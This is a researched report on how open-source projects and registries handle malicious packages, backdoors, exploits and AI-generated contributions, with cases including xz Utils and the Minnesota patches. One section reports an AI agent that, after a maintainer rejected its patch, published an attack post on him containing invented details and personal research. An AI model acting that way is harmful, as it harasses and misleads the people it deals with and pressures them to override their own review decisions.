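# How Open-Source Communities Govern Malicious Code, Exploits and Dual-Use Tools, and What Carries Over to Open AI Models and Agents

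## What is a hazardous contribution, and who can act on it?

Open-source software is software whose authors publish its source code, the text that programmers read and write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Most organisations with a website depend on some. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that about 71% of websites run on PHP, an open-source programming language. Nobody is in charge of the whole system. Programmers write code in separate projects, store it on hosts such as GitHub, and publish finished versions through registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Other people's computers then install the software from these registries automatically, by name.

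A contribution is anything that someone offers to a project or uploads to a host or registry, such as a patch, a package or an AI model. Some contributions can do harm, in ways so different that a sensible response to one would be useless or damaging for another.

### Four kinds of hazard

The clearest case of a hazardous contribution is code that is malicious by design. *Introducing OpenSSF's Malicious Packages Repository* (Brown and Harush Kadouri, 2023) distinguishes it from vulnerable code, whose weaknesses are unintended, by its author's intent to harm whoever installs it. *CHASE* (2026) describes one such package, which stole users' credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and was discovered in November 2024 after more than three and a half years on the PyPI registry and 37,100 downloads. Uploading it took no special skill, since PyPI accepts packages from anyone.

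An accidental flaw is a mistake in code that people otherwise want. In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two of them, known together as PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider run commands on a web server. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both were in parts of PHP that handle almost every request. A core developer had noticed one of them in 2024 while fixing something else. Because people still want the software, deleting it is not an option, so maintainers have to fix the flaw and get the fix to everyone who runs the software.

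An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. The security firm Calif had one for PHP, a minimal exploit running in a container (a sealed bundle of a program and everything it needs). *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how PHP's security team looked at it and immediately agreed that the problem was real. The same few lines would have worked equally well for an attacker, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. Not every advertised exploit works. Several screenshots circulating on social media at the time showed attacks that succeeded only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

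A dual-use tool has both legitimate and harmful uses and does not depend on one particular flaw. A standard example is Mimikatz, which extracts login credentials from the memory of a Windows computer. Penetration testers use tools like it to break into the networks of companies that hire them, and the hacking group APT28 has used Mimikatz in real intrusions. MITRE, the American non-profit behind a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, classifies Mimikatz as a "tool", meaning software that a defender or an adversary could use, and reserves "malware" for software intended for malicious purposes. The "tool" category also includes ordinary Windows utilities that list network connections or running programs, so attackers' use of a program is weak evidence that anyone should restrict it.

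The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Intent is not visible in the code itself, and an author can turn a harmless package into a malicious one with a single update. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a public database of malicious packages that excludes ordinary vulnerability reports but includes "security researcher activity" (OpenSSF, 2024). This suggests that its editors judge a package more by what it does than by what its author intended.

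It also matters who gets hurt. A person who installs a malicious package or runs a flawed program is the likely victim and will welcome a warning. A person who runs an exploit or an attack tool may be the attacker, and a "dangerous" label will not deter an attacker. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), makes much the same distinction for AI models, between harms that the person running the model wants and harms that this person would like to avoid. CISA thinks protections against unwanted harms are easier to build, because the person running the model cooperates, and expects malicious users to get around many of the protections against harms they intend.

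### From author to user

Suppose a programmer writes a small library that reads dates. Several parties stand between that programmer and the people who run the library, and each can respond to a hazard in some of five ways: refuse the code, label it, restrict it (leave it up but make it harder to reach), remove it, or warn people who already have it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
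| Project | Source code, past changes, who proposed each one | Refuse or reverse a change, publish a fix, warn users |
| Host | Stored code, accounts, abuse reports | Ask for a label, require a login, disable or remove |
| Registry | Uploaded packages, publishing accounts, download counts | Refuse, quarantine or remove a package, warn |
| Linux distribution or company | The code it chooses to build or install | Leave the code out, patch it, hold back or hurry an update |
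| User | What is installed, and rarely the code inside | Decline, update, change a setting, uninstall |

Someone is most likely to read the code line by line within the project itself. Its maintainers, who have the right to accept changes and publish releases, can reject a bad patch before anyone else has run it.

A host's staff have never read much of what it stores. GitHub forbids people to use the site to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malicious programs. It allows exploits and malware posted for research, and it assumes good intentions. It recommends but does not require that authors describe the danger in a disclaimer and give a contact address. If attackers abuse a posted tool very widely, GitHub may require people to log in to see that copy. It disables or removes the copy only as a last resort, and owners can appeal.

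Registries need stricter treatment because computers install packages from them without anyone checking the code first. GitHub also runs the npm registry, which it regards as a place for installing and running code, not for research, so an exploit that is acceptable on GitHub can be unacceptable on npm. A registry's staff see the package that the publisher uploaded, which may differ from the source code on the host. To learn what a package does, somebody generally has to run it. An OpenSSF project does this by installing each new package as it appears, recording the commands and network traffic, and checking them against a set of rules.

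Many people get their software from neither place. A Linux distribution such as Debian gathers programs from many projects, builds them and sends them to its users as one system. The PHP repair of October 2026 shows how much depends on these intermediaries. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation told Barnes that because the project ships only source code, the fix had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat, the official images on Docker Hub (a registry of ready-made containers) and all the images others build on those. The team also helped repair versions PHP no longer supports, and it gave companies that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, time to write rules to protect sites that were slow to update. The distributors received the patch in advance on the understanding that everyone would release together, but one of them, Chainguard, published more than six hours before the others.

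Users are the last to act, and they can ignore everyone before them. Those who could not update PHP immediately could turn off one setting for partial protection, but only if they had heard about it. Many services run versions so old that they no longer get fixes, which Tom's Hardware considers a deeper problem than PHP's shortage of staff.

### What foundations control, and what volunteers decide

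Some projects have a foundation, a non-profit that holds the project's assets, pays shared staff and sets common rules. It mostly pays for people's time, though from outside it can look like the project's management. The PHP Foundation (2026) reported that eleven contractors worked on PHP with its money in 2025. In May 2026 it announced a paid security lead, Dusch, to act as a go-between for researchers and maintainers in emergencies, while grants and volunteers were to cover what one person could not (The PHP Foundation, 2026).

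Accounts differ on how much developer time the money pays for. *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports only one full-time employee, and Tom's Hardware adds 14 "mostly part-time" contractors. Barnes writes that the foundation pays the developers who repaired PHP2Shell to work full time, and that this is why they could drop everything else. Both accounts can be true if those developers are contractors, not employees.

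After the 2024 discovery, PHP's security team drew up several repairs, but each had a drawback, and money did not settle the argument over which to choose. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock a server offline, and a third would have forced changes on thousands of extensions. The team worked by consensus and feared shipping the wrong repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the decision process as well as the lack of resources.

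A foundation has even less control over services that others run. OpenSSF can list a package as malicious, but the registry decides whether to take it down. Brown and Harush Kadouri complained in 2023 that registries often removed malicious packages without leaving a public record.

Volunteers work under the foundations, and most projects have volunteers but no foundation. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes open source as largely volunteer-driven, with people joining and leaving as they like. It attributes some of the concentration of power to the design of the hosting sites, where a project starts with one founding contributor who holds all the authority until they give some away, and most founders never do. Debian and Python moved to elected leadership, but Linux did not. The study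 covers 637 GitHub projects that have written down their rules, so its findings apply more to this organised minority than to other projects. In an ordinary project, one unpaid person with a day job may have to judge whether an odd-looking patch is sabotage or just clumsy.

### Why one decision rarely binds the others

Open-source licences let anyone copy, change and run the code for any purpose. The standard definition, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), requires a licence to let people redistribute the software and publish modified versions. The licence must not exclude any person, group or field of use, and its rights must pass to everyone who receives a copy, without a further agreement. According to the notes, the rule on fields of use is meant to keep business users included. The rule also protects unwelcome users, because a licence that forbids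 a harmful use does not meet the definition.

These terms allow anyone to copy the code but don't require anyone to distribute it. GitHub can remove a program that Debian keeps, and a company can keep using a program that both have removed. Each party decides only for its own service, so code that one refuses can remain available elsewhere. Copies usually spread through forks and mirrors.

A fork is a copy of a project that someone else owns and can develop separately. Programmers often fork a project, usually to prepare an improvement and send it back. According to GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy*, which covers copyright complaints, the company does not automatically disable forks when it disables the original, because they belong to other users, who may have changed them substantially or may have a legal right to use the material. A complainant has to name the forks too. For networks of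 more than a hundred copies, GitHub may accept a sworn statement that a representative sample infringes, and disable them all. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, if the owner deletes a public project, the forks survive and the oldest active one becomes the new parent.

A mirror is a copy of a whole registry kept by another organisation, often a university or cloud company, so that people nearby can download packages faster. Mirrors copy new packages quickly but remove deleted ones less reliably. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) traces part of the problem to the copying software, which in some set-ups does not pass on deletions. PyPI also does not formally notify mirrors when it removes something. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that a scan of PyPI mirrors, including those of Tsinghua University and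 Tencent, found over 1,000 malicious packages. People had downloaded one of them from mirrors more than 600 times.

Researchers study the copies that remain after deletion. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) describes a search of 23 mirrors for packages that the main registries had already deleted. The researchers had the code for 9,141 of the 23,730 malicious packages on their list. Deletion therefore gets rid of many packages, but nobody can count on it to get rid of any particular one.

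### Models, agents and skills

An AI model such as a large language model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers produce by training the model on data. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights. This is a narrower form of openness than that of open-source software. CISA points out that when developers publish the weights but not the training data, users can modify the model but have only a limited ability to understand it or fix its weaknesses.

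Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on a published collection of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board. The resulting chatbot, GPT-4chan, posted more than 30,000 messages on that board, and Kilcher put the model on Hugging Face, the best-known host for AI models. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, use the case to show why models are hard to moderate. A model contains content, because it can reproduce material it was trained on, and it is also a tool that others can use for purposes its maker never considered. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool". Security researchers make the same argument for Mimikatz.

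An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A skill is a bundle of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do. People share skills much as they share packages, and either can be malicious by design. In a skill, however, the harmful part may be a plain English instruction that the agent follows.

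Three questions apply to every mechanism that communities use against these hazards, whether they share packages or models. Can anyone recognise the harm by reading the contribution or running it? Can one party stop the contribution at a single point, or do forks, mirrors and rival hosts keep it in circulation? Can anyone undo the harm afterwards? It took more than three and a half years for anyone to recognise the package that stole AWS credentials as harmful. Removing it from PyPI cut off the main source, but mirrors may still have had copies, and everyone who had installed it still had to replace their credentials.

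## How do projects decide whose code to accept?

Most projects take patches from strangers. A maintainer often knows only the sender's name, email address and some earlier patches, and has to decide whether to put the code into software that other people will run. Projects use several checks to make this reasonably safe, but most of them catch honest mistakes better than deceit.

Projects tend to write down how to submit code before they write down who may accept it. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, traced the written rules of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source toolkits for building AI models, through 109 documents and more than 1,700 recorded changes. Rules on submitting and accepting code generally appeared early and changed often. Many rules about roles, such as how someone becomes a maintainer, came later and differed more between projects.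 All three projects are large and mature, and a small project may settle such questions by email instead of writing formal rules.

### What each check catches

The first step is review. Someone other than the author reads the patch, asks questions, and either rejects it or merges it into the project. The project's history records the merged change as a commit. A good reviewer will notice code that is obviously wrong or does not fit the rest of the program, but a flaw that appears only in combination with code elsewhere is much harder to see.

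People whose patches keep passing review may eventually receive commit rights, which let them merge code themselves. Earning these rights can take months or years of useful work, which filters out careless and impatient people. But granting them also removes a check, because in many projects people with commit rights no longer need anyone's approval.

Sign-off deals with where the code came from. Everyone who sends a patch to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must add a line with their name certifying, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit it. People can lie when they sign, so the requirement mostly helps with contributors who hadn't thought about whose code they were sending. It also gives the project a name to go back to if a problem turns up later.

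Under two-person approval, a second maintainer must approve every change before it goes in, even one written by a maintainer. This check is the best suited to stopping a dishonest insider or someone using a maintainer's stolen account. Many projects can't rely on it because it needs two active maintainers and they barely have one.

Finally, maintainers can sign a release with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who downloads the file can then confirm that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but a valid signature isn't evidence that the signer is honest.

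### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's review process by sending patches that looked like small repairs but were meant to introduce flaws. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". They sent them under two invented names, "George Acosta" and "James Bond", without asking anyone in the project for permission.

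*Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what happened to each patch. The report came from the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers. Five patches had gone out under the false names, but one was a sincere fix that a researcher sent from a computer already set up for the experiment. Another was accidentally correct because the researchers had misunderstood the part of the kernel they were trying to break, and the maintainer rightly accepted it. Reviewers found that the other three were wrong. One reviewer, who thought the sender was a beginner, explained how to repair the patch, and the board was particularly angry about that wasted effort.

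The board concluded that review had worked as intended. Review did work on these three bad patches, but three is a very small test, and the board was judging its own community's work.

The ban came later, after a different batch of patches. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, accepted the researchers' paper in November 2020, and other researchers objected to its ethics. The university's ethics board appears to have granted the study an exemption the following month. In April 2021, after seven months of silence, someone from the same research group sent a batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, thought they were part of the same study, which the sender denied. On April 20 he told maintainers to reject everything from the university's addresses, and he began reviewing everything they had already accepted.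 Six days later the researchers withdrew the paper.

The board's re-review covered 435 commits, which it sorted as follows.

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of repair | 39 |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already fixed them | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

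The 39 include the accidentally correct patch, which the maintainers removed because its author had signed with a false name. Lu told the board that all the patches his group sent before the experiment were in good faith, and Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, thanked the group for that earlier work. So reviewers had accepted more than sixty flawed patches, roughly one in seven, from people who were trying to help. This seems to be better evidence about review than the experiment was. An attacker who wants to add a flaw to the kernel only needs a patch that looks about as sound as a well-meaning researcher's mistake, and will not disclose the flaw afterwards.

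TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that Kroah-Hartman reversed 37 patches during the clean-up, and that more than 80 developers helped with the reviews and repairs.

Kernel developers and outsiders argued about consent in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One of the researchers who had complained to the conference said that wasting people's time without their agreement is a harm, and that academics have no right to decide for themselves when to inflict it. Another reader found this overblown and compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. The reply was that someone senior at the company authorises those emails. In the UMN case, the university had no review that took the maintainers' interests seriously, and the kernel had no obvious person who could have agreed to a test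 without warning every reviewer.

The ban drew criticism too. One commenter thought Kroah-Hartman should have taken his suspicions to the board before stopping a whole university on his own authority. It also didn't catch everything, because some of the researchers had used private email addresses, which the kernel developers had to track down separately. But the ban got results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board advised the university to find an experienced developer to check its patches and research plans, and warned of "a chilly reception" until it did. The university, which had a reputation to protect and wanted to keep working with the kernel, apologised.

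### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing files, and almost every Linux system includes it. For years one unpaid volunteer in Finland, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) sets out how he lost control of it.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021, and more useful ones followed. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long, and a "Dennis Ens" joined in the next month. In June Collin answered that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health and suggested that he hand over part of the work. Neither person's email address seems to have appeared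 anywhere else on the internet, and whoever was behind Tan most likely invented both people. By the end of June Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Tan was merging code directly by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Collin also had bug reports sent to both of them, and Tan became the contact for a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs for faults.

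On February 24, 2024, Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on some widely used Linux systems without logging in. Tan then urged the people who package software for distributions to adopt the new version. In early March, Red Hat found errors in the new code during testing. Tan supplied an explanation and a supposed fix, and released a second version that still contained the backdoor.

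No reviewer found the backdoor in xz. Andres Freund noticed over several weeks that remote logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time, and he kept looking until he found the cause (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He privately warned Debian and a list of distributors on March 28, and told the public the next day. By then the backdoor had reached the test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable systems that most servers run.

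The malicious code got hardly any review. One person wrote it, approved it, built the release, signed it and answered the bug reports. The signatures on the bad releases were valid. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, says that Tan had created and signed both. A rule requiring a second approval would have helped only if someone had been available to give it, and exhaustion was why Collin had promoted Tan.

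A contributor to DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) points out that before xz, attackers had become maintainers of other projects simply by asking the overworked owners. The xz operation took more patience. The same contributor says analysts later found similar attempts elsewhere, and suspects this was more because analysts had started looking than because xz had inspired new attackers.

Collin cut off Tan's access and moved the project's website back to an address that only he controlled. He could do this because Tan had never had access to anything outside GitHub. GitHub had suspended both men's accounts and disabled the project, so Collin could not use its main repository for several days. He published clean releases and notes on his review of the code in May 2024, and opened an account for donations in January 2025. Some distributions changed how they obtain the program. Arch Linux,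 for example, started building it from the public source history instead of the release file that a maintainer prepares by hand, because the two had not matched in the bad releases.

None of that would identify another attacker like Jia Tan. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found that only eight of Tan's commits were malicious and that the rest looked like ordinary development. Tan had reviewed other people's code, improved the project's tools and dealt with its users, as a keen volunteer would. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) observes that after the attack people worked on technical controls over releases, but nobody had tried to detect such behaviour automatically in other projects. Any such detector's false alarms would fall on genuine volunteers, whom tired maintainers need most.

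### Exclusion by legal status

The kernel's next well-known exclusion was over compliance, not conduct. On October 18, 2024, Kroah-Hartman deleted several names from the file that lists who maintains each part of the kernel. The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* puts the number at eleven. Kroah-Hartman's message cited "various compliance requirements" and said that the people could return if they supplied sufficient documentation, but it did not specify the requirements or which documents would be sufficient.

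Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed several days later that the removals were connected with sanctions on Russia. He also made it plain that he had no sympathy with the complaints, as The Insider's *I'm Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* reports. The legal advice came out only afterwards. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, quotes the version that another maintainer, James Bottomley, was allowed to publish. It said that nobody could be listed as a maintainer if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions lists, fell under one of its sanctions programmes, or belonged to a company on the lists. Working with such people would also be restricted.

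The rule therefore depended on a person's employer, but much of the coverage described it as a rule about nationality. For example, the summary above *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* (Saran, 2024) said that Russian developers could no longer help maintain the code. The project encouraged that reading by acting before it explained why.

Nobody accused the eleven of writing bad code. A maintainer with a good record over many years can still lose the position because of something outside the project, with no obvious way to appeal within it. By contrast, the Minnesota researchers knew what they had done and what the board wanted from them. Open-source licences do not prevent such exclusion, because they give nobody a right to a role in the project. A group like the kernel's also depends on a foundation and on companies that must obey the law where they operate.

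### Code written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce a patch that looks reasonable, and projects have responded with two broad kinds of rule.

Some projects forbid or restrict AI-generated code. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted in April 2024 to ban contributions made with AI language tools because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another free operating system, adopted a slightly softer rule the next month. It presumes that code from a language model is tainted, meaning that someone else may own it, and requires written approval from the core team before anyone commits it. In June 2025 QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, decided to decline any contribution believed to contain AI-generated material. The project argued that contributors can hardly certify the origin of code when they sign off on it if nobody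 can say where the model got it.

The Linux kernel uses the same certificate but accepts AI-assisted code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the sign-off line, because only a human can legally certify the code. The human who submits it must review all of it and take responsibility. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers agreed that people must answer for their patches and disclose their tools, and that purely machine-made submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but made no commitment to enforce it. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a similar rule in January 2026. Contributors may use AI, but they must read the result before asking anyone else to and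 be able to answer questions about it.

Banning AI-written code and requiring contributors to disclose it both depend on honesty, because a reviewer usually cannot prove that a patch came from a model. A ban is quicker to apply, since a maintainer who recognises AI-written code can close the patch without arguing about its quality. Disclosure lets the project keep useful contributions but gives the maintainer more to read.

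Kernel developers also disagree about what a disclosure should record. Contributors have to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the model they used. In July, Brauner (2026, *coding-assistants*) proposed recording only that a language model had helped, arguing that naming products advertises them and adds little information. According to the accompanying discussion, at least one maintainer had been deleting the lines altogether. But the Minnesota re-review was possible because developers could search the kernel's history for particular names. If a model turned out to make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly, they would want to search for its patches in the same way.

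### The agent that answered back

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026 they were receiving so many poor AI-assisted patches that they required every contribution to have a human who could show that they understood the change.

In February 2026 an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a patch that offered a small speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. Willison (2026) points out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had picked a task marked "Good first issue". Projects use that label to help newcomers find suitable work, so even a correct patch from an agent takes a task meant for a person.

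Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh writes in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent went through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of prejudice and of fearing for his value as a programmer. The agent later posted an apology and kept sending patches to other projects.

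It is unclear how much of this a person directed. The agent's owner came forward anonymously about a week later, and Shambaugh discussed their account in a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, subtitled *The Operator Came Forward*. The owner described a social experiment with very little supervision, in which most instructions were five to ten words long. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The file that set the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but nothing that an ordinary reader would call malicious. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the post without instruction, a 20% chance that the owner had directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. These are the victim's own estimates, and they rest partly on an anonymous person's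 claims. He thinks it makes little practical difference which is true, because either way this sort of harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace.

Shambaugh described the post as the agent's attempt to bully its way into software by attacking the maintainer. The attempt failed, and he took it calmly. But like the 2022 emails to Collin, the post publicly accused one volunteer of standing in everyone's way. Whoever was behind those emails had to invent the complainers and write their messages over several weeks, while an agent can do the same work in an afternoon, under as many names as its owner likes.

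### Does a good record still mean anything?

A contributor's record used to show that the person could write decent code. It also suggested good intentions, because few people would do years of unpaid work in order to betray a project. The xz attack had already made a good record weaker evidence of good intentions before agents were common. Patches that take little effort to produce weaken that evidence further, since an attacker could patiently build helpful records for many contributor accounts at once and wait for any of them to earn commit rights. No case in the sources shows anyone doing this successfully with agents, but nothing in the ordinary process of earning trust would prevent it.

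Bans are also less effective against anonymous agents. The University of Minnesota cared about being shut out, but the owner of an anonymous agent who loses an account can open another. Shambaugh points out that no company could switch the agent off, because it ran on somebody's own computer with a mixture of models.

Maintainers have mostly responded by trying to make the sender do more of the work. Matplotlib requires a person to explain the change, and the kernel requires a human signature. Both rules are meant to restore the effort that writing the code used to require. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, stresses that matplotlib's policy was clear and public and that the agent's owner had ignored it, which suggests that a written rule has limited effect by itself. An agent can also produce a convincing explanation of its own patch, so the rule discourages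 lazy people more than determined ones.

Others worry more about the maintainers' time than about attackers. A participant in *Community Considerations Around AI Contributions*, a discussion among developers of scientific Python software, said that big projects have always been short of reviewers, and that AI has made the shortage worse because contributions are now even easier to send. Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, makes a similar complaint in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* about people who use AI to hunt for bug bounties and show no interest in the projects themselves. Tired reviewers are also a security problem, as Collin's case showed.

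Projects could also check who contributors really are. Participants at a government meeting on software security, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), thought it important to identify the people behind software and judge how far to trust them. The kernel's maintainers already do a little of this. They refuse patches from people they know to be anonymous, with rare exceptions for contributors whose real identity a few maintainers know. Identity checks would make it harder to run a dozen false contributors and would make bans easier to enforce. They would also drive away people with good reasons to hide their names, and make it easier to exclude others because of where they work. Even then, the checks would reveal little about intent, as with the Minnesota researchers, who were real people with university posts.

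Giving less weight to a contributor's good record is probably the more promising approach. A project can accept someone's patches for years and still refuse to let that person merge code, build releases and handle bug reports alone. Large projects have enough people to divide the work this way. In 2022, xz would have needed a second trustworthy volunteer, and Jia Tan was the only volunteer available.

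## What happens when a package turns out to be malicious?

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the right to publish xz. Most registry attackers don't have to wait, because anyone can open a PyPI account and publish a new package the same day. So a malicious package is usually available before anyone has looked at it, and the damage depends on how soon someone notices and how fast the registry reacts.

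### From upload to advisory

PyPI requires very little of publishers when they upload a package. Since the start of 2024, they have had to use two-factor authentication, which means a password plus a second proof such as a code from a phone. The registry rejects some malformed files and flags new names that look like misspellings of popular ones, but nobody reads the code before it is published. PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files in its review of the year.

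Outside security companies and independent researchers do most of the searching for malware on PyPI. They scan new packages and report suspicious ones, and PyPI lets trusted reporters send reports directly from their own software. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the first year in that job, lists only 76 people who had reported malware by mid-2024, three of whom had each sent more than 200 reports.

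Ordinary users can report a package too, through a button on its page. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved*, only logged-in users can see the button, and PyPI asks them on the form to link to the code that worries them.

An administrator then checks the report. Until August 2024 the administrator's main option was to delete the whole project, which is practically irreversible, so a mistake could destroy somebody's legitimate work. PyPI administrators can now quarantine the project first, which hides it from the index that installers use and stops the owner from changing it, but keeps its files and history. The engineer who built the feature wanted colleagues to be able to quarantine projects from a phone at night or on holiday. In the first few months administrators quarantined about 140 projects and later cleared only one, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine*. That project's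 author had deliberately made the code unreadable, which PyPI forbids, and fixed it when asked.

If the package is malicious, administrators delete it and often block anyone from using the name again. Deletion doesn't help people who have already installed the package, so the last step is a public advisory that lists the affected versions. People and automatic tools can use it to check whether they have installed one of them. OpenSSF's malicious-packages database collects these advisories from several registries in one format.

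### Why most checks come after publication

npm has long scanned packages itself, but until recently it also acted after they were available. In April 2026 GitHub wrote that people published more than 30,000 npm packages a day, that hundreds of these contained malicious code, and that a person confirmed each detection before the company acted. If the scanner wrongly flagged even 1% of packages, it would hold up hundreds of innocent ones daily. The same error rate on PyPI's 3.9 million files a year would produce more than a hundred false alarms a day.

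One per cent may be optimistic. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* tested several scanners on 1,556 malicious and 549 harmless packages. One scanner flagged 86% of the harmless packages. VirusTotal, which combines many detectors, missed 54% of the malicious ones. Harmless packages also open network connections and delete files, so simple rules cannot tell them apart from malware. The test dates from 2023, and newer scanners may do better.

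In July 2026 npm began scanning new versions for malware before publishing them rather than after. The automated check typically delays a version by about five minutes, after which npm publishes it, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says that publishers can appeal a block, and that authors of legitimate tools that resemble malware must declare them and explain their use.

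OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but doubts the scanner. GitHub had just explained why a person must confirm every detection, and no person can do that for hundreds of packages in five minutes. The company had published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. OpenSourceMalware expected the scan to stop copies of known malware but miss packages that turn malicious in a later update. But the scan missed some copies too. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security firm Aikido found four newly published packages carrying exactly the same malicious code as a well-documented attack in May. Four misses are too few to estimate the overall catch rate, but exact copies should have been the easiest malware to recognise.

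Funding also explains the difference between the two registries. Microsoft owns npm through GitHub, while PyPI belongs to the Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, and relies on grants for its security work. Early grants from Amazon Web Services and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, paid for the security engineer's post and a separate project to improve malware reporting. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security backed by large technology companies, now supports the post. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) found that the engineer, Mike Fiedler, was still the only full-time safety employee, supported by a handful of volunteer administrators.

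Other donors pay for particular jobs. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, funded a security audit of PyPI that finished in April 2026 (Hopper (2026), in *PyPI's Second Audit Found 14 Bugs. Two Remain*). The AI company Anthropic promised the foundation $1.5 million over two years. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* reports that the plans include tools to review every upload automatically, so that PyPI would no longer depend on people reporting malicious packages.

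### How long malicious packages stay available

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that they stayed available for 209 days on average.

Registries have become faster, but these figures don't measure the same thing. The 209 days start when the attacker published the package, while PyPI's four hours start when somebody reported it. PyPI's statistics therefore leave out packages that nobody reports. Fiedler's review includes the time before the report, and it shows the total time online falling from months to hours during 2024. However, he left out nights and weekends and could count only the packages that people had found.

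Some packages still last for years, like the one that stole AWS credentials from 2021 to 2024. In October 2026, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described a group of attackers who had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

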